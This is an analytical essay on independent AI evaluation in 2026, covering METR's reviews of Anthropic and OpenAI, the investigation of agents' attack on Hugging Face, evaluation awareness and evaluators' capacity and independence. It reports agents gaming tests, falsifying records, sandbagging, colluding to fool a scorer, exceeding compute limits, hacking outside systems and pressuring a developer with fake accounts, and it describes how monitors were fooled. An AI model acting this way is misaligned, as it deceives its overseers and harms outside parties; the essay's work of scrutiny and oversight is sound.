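METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment that winter. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity depended on the company's safeguards. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's permission to disclose any confidential facts it wanted to include in the public report, and then wrote that report.

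Most of the evidence of a motive comes from agents cheating on tasks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task when the task was hard enough. One agent that was meant to make a program run faster disabled the timer instead. Another obtained the answer key and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating.

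Companies usually limit how much computing power an agent may use, and an agent might get around the limit just to finish a task. One agent whose account had run out of credit went online, found a free AI model and used that. An agent might also secretly run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers, which would go far beyond cheating on a test. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

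The agents' abilities were uneven. They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. But an agent trying to stay hidden gets little feedback until somebody catches it. 80,000 Hours describes a set of 32 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them good and half bad. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

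To assess a model's opportunity to misbehave, METR drew on the work of David Rein, a staff member and one of the inventors of its time-horizon method, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that they would have caught him almost at once if they had also been reading his notes. A model working on a hard problem had to write its notes where a monitor could read them, so METR thought that the models of that spring would find the same attack very hard. Rein expected that a misbehaving model could take a few small steps, but that Anthropic would catch it within days or at most weeks.

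METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change within months.

The reassuring half of that conclusion assumes that the company is looking. Two months after METR published it, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI knowing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The conclusion also covers four companies, although Rein had tested only Anthropic's defences. The other three might have had better or worse monitoring than Anthropic, and METR relied mainly on their own descriptions.

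METR let companies withdraw from the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether another joined and then left. Withdrawing would have appealed most to a company with something to hide, so an exercise on these terms will tend to make the industry look somewhat better than it is.

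METR was open about its other compromises. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said the companies removed nothing important except where noted, but this was its own judgment of what was important, and they did remove some interesting details. The companies saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and it tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

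### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 already scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so they could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

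METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%, so sixteen such answers can't show that the risk is very low.

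Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first put the chance at 50% or higher. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. One of them never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no", explaining to METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR reported more accurately that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered.

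A single miscounted answer matters here because nearly a third of the respondents had initially pointed the other way, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but people may be less willing to give a worrying answer to a colleague than to a form. The form's wording also leaned toward the lower risk level. It described the survey as a main input for "ruling out" the higher level, or ruling it in, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

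The survey was meant to support Anthropic's argument that the danger is low for now if a model can't fully automate AI research. METR also objected to that argument, saying that even without full automation, a model might do all the programming and run all the experiments while people only chose the direction, which could still make AI progress far faster.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The public use came after the release, so it could not have informed Anthropic's decision to release the model. METR's agreement therefore does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for its conclusion at the time.

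METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. It had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. In the four-company pilot, by contrast, a company could have left without anyone noticing.

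### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to one another, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

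The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in, which the test's developers had not realised. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they noticed one another through a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks.

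Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They did not just submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer by replacing the target software, falsifying their own records or tampering with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The investigators think the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked more than they wanted to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

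The transcripts partly support Amodei's description of a devoted collective. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. But their shared goal was a passing score, which is much narrower than the internet takeover Amodei feared.

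In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified something, always on a small scale. Transcripts are the main evidence for anyone investigating an AI agent, and an evaluator who can see only the transcript may not know that a command recorded there differs from the one the agent ran.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They went back once to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and once because they had found gaps in it, which OpenAI filled with a broader set of transcripts. On the last visit, they learned that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name. They would have published that mistake if they had stopped after two days. Even with six days, they had far more material than three people could read, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents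 that they called "often-unreliable".

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The 91-page report therefore describes in detail what the agents did, but not how OpenAI came to train agents that would do it. METR has since said that investigators in a fuller inquiry would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, they would also test what happens when developers leave parts of that data out.

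OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it beforehand and did not vouch for it in their report.

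### Twice as fast

METR's pre-release checks of new models are much shallower than this. In its September report on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

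Over the same months, another METR team studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

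The team wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. Most members concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterwards, for example, the ratio would be 1.9. The answer depends a good deal on how METR did the calculation:

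| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval in the main analysis understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of models. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the speed-up since. There is fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but much weaker evidence for the figure of two.

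METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought the biggest factor was probably hiring. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for a training run, and the idea being tested may be wrong.

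*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's guess to estimate how much AI alone speeds up progress. If several causes multiply to double the speed, and AI accounts for 80% of that doubling, then AI alone makes progress 2^0.8 times faster, or about 1.7 times. Largely because of METR's assessment, all of these forecasters now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, provided nobody deliberately slows development. That forecast relies heavily on a guess about the 80% share. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

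### An early warning

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to precede the danger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how Anthropic defines the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. Overall progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than extra computing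 power or some other input.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered that figure more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

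The public statement was literally defensible, but it gave the false impression that the company was far from its threshold. When the margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03. A company with a threshold of exactly two can therefore cross it and still honestly report, for quite some time, that it hasn't.

On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, a stronger claim than her METR colleagues had made about the July models. She had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The choice of baseline leaves some room to disagree. METR measured the speed-up against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI was much help. If Anthropic had a faster period that counts under the policy, the speed-up would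 be smaller.

### What readers can still check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter because they largely determine whether the research will keep accelerating.

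Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since every competitor would be interested in a detailed account of how it had doubled its pace. But the same reason would justify removing nearly all the evidence from any study of this subject, and no outsider can judge whether a particular cut was necessary.

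Readers can still check part of the benchmark analysis, because METR published its estimates under different assumptions and anyone can compare the released models' scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in the trend. Adding the internal models makes a lasting change look much more likely, but outsiders can't test those models. They also can't check how METR divided the credit between AI and other causes, or the basis for its expectations about bottlenecks. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

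METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, which may be true but goes further than METR's own statement.

News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. But METR's finding concerned well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3.

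Anthropic also stopped METR from finishing a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. The public knows this only because the terms left METR free to mention it, which was an improvement on the spring pilot. The check would have been useful because a company that says it is pacing itself for the sake of safety has little better evidence to offer than how it uses its computing power.

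### Where they disagreed and what changed

In both reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research, METR agreed with the company's overall judgement of the risk. It disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough in February, and about how close the July models were to the threshold. There was less to disagree about with OpenAI, because the Hugging Face investigation did not cover OpenAI's own account or plans.

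The companies were quickest to fix technical faults. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic patched weaknesses in its monitoring as Rein found them, at least one within a day. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

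Anthropic also seems willing to revise its documents. METR published two versions of its review of the February report, writing one of them in the expectation that Anthropic would correct its description of the survey. In March, METR (2026) had already reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March.

The most important change may be to the threshold for automated AI research. In the spring, METR had objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. The policy that took effect in July measures acceleration, much as METR's objection implied it should, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on the updated threshold. METR had also asked for better early indicators than a staff survey, and by August it had at least one from Anthropic that it could use to calculate a speed-up. These changes answer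 METR's criticism, though Anthropic may have made them for its own reasons, since its older tests were no longer much use.

Anthropic's public statements have also moved closer to METR's position. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast. In its early November filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its research may simply have sped up in between, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell.

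OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more data when they asked for it, and drew on their work in its own report. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent another such attack, so the public has only OpenAI's own claims about that.

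## Whether evaluators can keep up with the models

METR spent two and a half months on a single question, how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. In the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released four models. Evaluators are short of people and time, and many also doubt the tests they would run with more of both. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR story from the week of the accord, reported that "questions abound" about the state of the science (Huo, 2026).

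The UK AI Security Institute has described independent tests as a useful snapshot of what a system can do, but considered the science too young for them to certify that a system is safe. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) is harsher, arguing that many alternatives to benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that produce a score), such as case-by-case audits, still fall far short of systematic assessment.

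*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating every safety test as an experiment and asking what it measured and what claims the result supports. A biologist who finds less of a protein in treated cells doesn't yet know whether the cells are making less of it or breaking it down faster. Likewise, a test in which a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests shows only how the model responds to those requests as worded. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built.

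### Tests that models outgrow

No test can measure ability beyond its hardest task. If a model passes nearly every task, its score gives only a minimum for its ability, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs to know the maximum.

According to *Progress Report September-November 2025* (METR, 2025), most of the tasks behind METR's time-horizon measure took people eight hours or less, and the leading models could already finish many of them. METR was building longer tasks, but not fast enough to keep up. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices in an open-ended research task. But it solved tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve.

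METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Its tasks weren't enough to establish this, so METR also relied on the general trend in capabilities and a little information from Anthropic. When models outgrow an evaluator's tests, the evaluator becomes more dependent on the company it is checking. Trends are also a poor substitute for tests because they can miss a model that jumps ahead of the trend, which is the kind an evaluator most needs to catch.

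Harder tasks are expensive to build. If METR has three skilled people do a week-long task to time it, it pays for 120 hours of work. A month-long task needs 480 hours, and models may be finishing such tasks within a year. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

Cybersecurity testers have the same trouble. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after news of the Hugging Face attack, reports that Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said there was "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, he said, companies may be training on the test.

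A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal says EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet by itself.

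A model can also get a high score by cheating, and an evaluator who misses the cheating will overestimate the model's skill and underestimate its willingness to break rules. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating but warns that it may miss some, so the institute's counts of cheating are minimums.

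Pre-release tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, then restored limited access.

More benchmarks of the usual kind might add little. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harms that depend on context. The eight scores therefore contain much less information than eight independent measures would.

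### What the 96% figure means

Evaluation awareness is a different problem, because it can spoil a test that is hard enough and well designed.

The British government's testers at UK AISI report in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's release document for GPT-6.2 Astra also describes more signs that the model recognised the tests. Chinese models recognise tests too. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness.

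Anthropic used a stricter definition for Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test transcript, and a judge model scored how much a sense of being tested had shaped its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score was high enough to indicate an effect on a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the 96% are compatible, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway.

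The 96% figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved better because it suspected a test. It also doesn't show how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so nearly as often, test results might still be a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour.

A simple formula shows what is missing. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, p the rate at which it misbehaves in those runs, and q the rate at which it misbehaves in the rest. The evaluator then observes

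misbehaviour rate = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in about 0.5% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave there about 9% of the time, or 18 times as often. A model that misbehaves 0.5% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would produce the same test result, but its rate in ordinary work would also be 0.5%.

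An evaluator can try to tell these two models apart by looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention suspecting a test. In 500 runs there would be about 20 of these, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of such runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of behaving well in all 20. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 20, because models can recognise a test without writing that down, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

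There is fairly good evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, but the size of the effect varies. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved nearly twice as often when experimenters removed its remarks about being tested. A forum post by Ivanov quotes an Anthropic release document that describes a similar experiment. When Anthropic suppressed one of a model's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately but stayed below the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

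*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes a 2025 project by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Their training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, though the researchers thought greater awareness of being tested had probably caused part of the drop. o3 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of runs before the training and 4.5% after it. That increase of about two percentage points can't account for most of a drop of nearly 13, so either the training largely worked or much of the awareness was unspoken.

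A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

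Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the scenario wasn't real. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, since the suspicion may be the reason it behaved well.

Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training improved them or because they noticed the test. cheema complains that Anthropic has offered little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the model's good results.

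### Looking beyond the test

One response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model continues a real conversation from its opening. The conversation contains few signs of a test because nobody wrote it as one, and OpenAI found that this seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. But the method finds only problems that appear in the sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. Outside evaluators would also need access to the company's customer conversations, and Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR's embedded team.

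Evaluators with access to a model's internals can try to keep it from recognising a test, as Anthropic did by suppressing internal representations. The method depends on finding the right representation. Other representations that Anthropic tried had much smaller effects, and a model may recognise tests in ways that researchers haven't found.

Records of training and internal use provide evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves on the day of a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes monitoring models in training and in use inside the company, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to expose faults. Training records can show what the company rewarded, while records of internal use show the model doing real work, when it presumably has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI discovered the faults in its long-running model this way, but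 only after the model was already at work inside the company.

Someone also has to find the relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cyber tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four.

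This episode supports the case for outside evaluators, since Anthropic found its mistake while preparing to show its records to one. It also shows how much there is to search. UK AISI reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so the search may get harder.

### Twenty-four person-months

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. They are assessing four claims, on subjects ranging from OpenAI's training to its internal use of models, and an equal split would give each claim six person-months. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about six and a half person-months, so six seems reasonable if Apollo's claims are no harder to assess than METR's question was.

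Apollo's team has nowhere near enough time to read all of OpenAI's records. At 160 working hours a month, the team has 3,840 hours, enough to read about 46,000 transcripts at five minutes each if its members did nothing else. Claude reviewed 200 times as many in Anthropic's search. OpenAI may have more or fewer records than Anthropic, but Apollo will have to sample them or leave most of the reading to software.

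This kind of work is far from covering every model. Spending 24 person-months on each of Google's four recent releases would take 96 person-months, which would require about 60 evaluators to finish within the same seven weeks. The actual number would be lower because related models share much of their training and safeguards, so evaluators would not have to start again each time. But even at a quarter of the effort, evaluating one company's models would take 15 people working continuously.

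Evaluators get little time to test a model before its release. METR had about three weeks for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and ten working days for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR (2026) ran five tasks in those ten days, called the evaluation preliminary, and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days to test a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company limits how many requests it accepts. They soon reach the limit, so they can't run large tests in time. A company could fix this at little expense by raising the limit.

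Evaluators who are already inside a company depend less on these short windows. METR (2026) published its brief pre-release findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, nearly seven weeks after writing them. Its longer study of Anthropic, which covered an early version of the same model, had come out four days earlier. METR recommends the longer study for a broader understanding of how far AI is automating Anthropic's research.

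The same few people do much of this work. Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment with a third author, and both also contributed to METR's November update on capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". The chapter they reviewed, in Anthropic's August risk report, makes eight main claims, several with subclaims, and lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations.

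METR's budget is small by the industry's standards. In late 2025 it told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all, though it may have raised more or less. In the spring it hired researchers, engineers and an experienced chief operating officer, which it credited to generous donors. But EquiStamp's twenty unpublished flaws would cost 7% to 13% of a $15 million annual budget.

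Governments can't easily keep up either. In its first two years, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, or a little over one a month. Google alone was releasing models at about twice that rate in autumn 2026.

### What more money could buy

Anthropic and Accenture are offering by far the largest sum, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the combined total, which would be $400 million a year if spread evenly, nearly 27 times what METR was seeking for 2026. Anthropic said in its announcement that the money is for "building capacity in this area", which could include training staff and writing software as well as testing models.

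Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads. Then $400 million would pay for 800 people and $15 million for 30. The larger sum would cover the 60 people needed to study Google's models in depth. Finding 800 people who can read a training run and recognise scheming would be much harder than paying for them, and they would need a lot of time from the companies' engineers.

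New entrants can add capacity sooner. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models and runs 17 benchmarks of its own. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December and describes it as a first step. Both can test models already on sale, so they don't have to wait for access inside a company. But testing models after release means they usually find problems once the public already has the model, and they can't see what happened in training. They take some routine testing off METR and Apollo, but they can't do the work that needs inside access.

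Automation could make testing much cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues borrowed a technique from school exams that uses each answer to help choose the most informative next question. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The technique could also catch simple forms of sandbagging and cases where a company had swapped the model behind a service. These savings apply to benchmarks made up of many short questions, not to week-long software tasks, which are among the most expensive to build and run.

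Models can also take over some of the reading, as Claude did for Anthropic. The company's August risk report includes Claude's review of its assessment of misalignment risk. So far, models seem better at searching than at deciding what to search for. METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed for them useful, and Newsroom America notes that training by reward is harder to apply to such work, because nobody can define or quickly confirm success.

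A model that checks related models may also share their faults. If Claude tends to accept a bad excuse when writing, it may accept the same excuse in a transcript it is checking. People can check a sample of its verdicts, but reading one in a hundred of the 9.2 million transcripts, at five minutes each, would take about twice as many hours as Apollo's whole team has at OpenAI.

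## Whether evaluators are independent of the companies

Much of the new money for evaluation comes from the companies being evaluated. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to assess its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, though neither exists yet. Non-profit evaluators such as METR take no such fees, but their critics argue that they depend on the companies in less obvious ways, through free computing, wealthy donors, former colleagues and the hope of being invited back.

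Anthropic defined an independent evaluator in October as one that holds no equity in the company it evaluates and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. No embedded evaluator fully meets the operational requirement, because none can work without the company's permission. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and readers need to know how strong each tie to the company is and in which direction it would bias a report.

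### Fees and free tokens

Accenture has more at stake than its fee. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A finding that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for Accenture's engineers and clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule the company out as an embedded evaluator because of this other business.

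Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. Even if all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion went to Accenture, it would bring in $200 million a year, well under 1% of the firm's revenue. But the people at Faculty who lead the work on Anthropic's models could still feel pressure to keep Anthropic as a client. Enron's fees were also under 1% of revenue at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, yet they mattered a great deal to the partners who handled the account.

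METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the frontier ones. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several companies also give it free access for research when it isn't evaluating anything for them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis in its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

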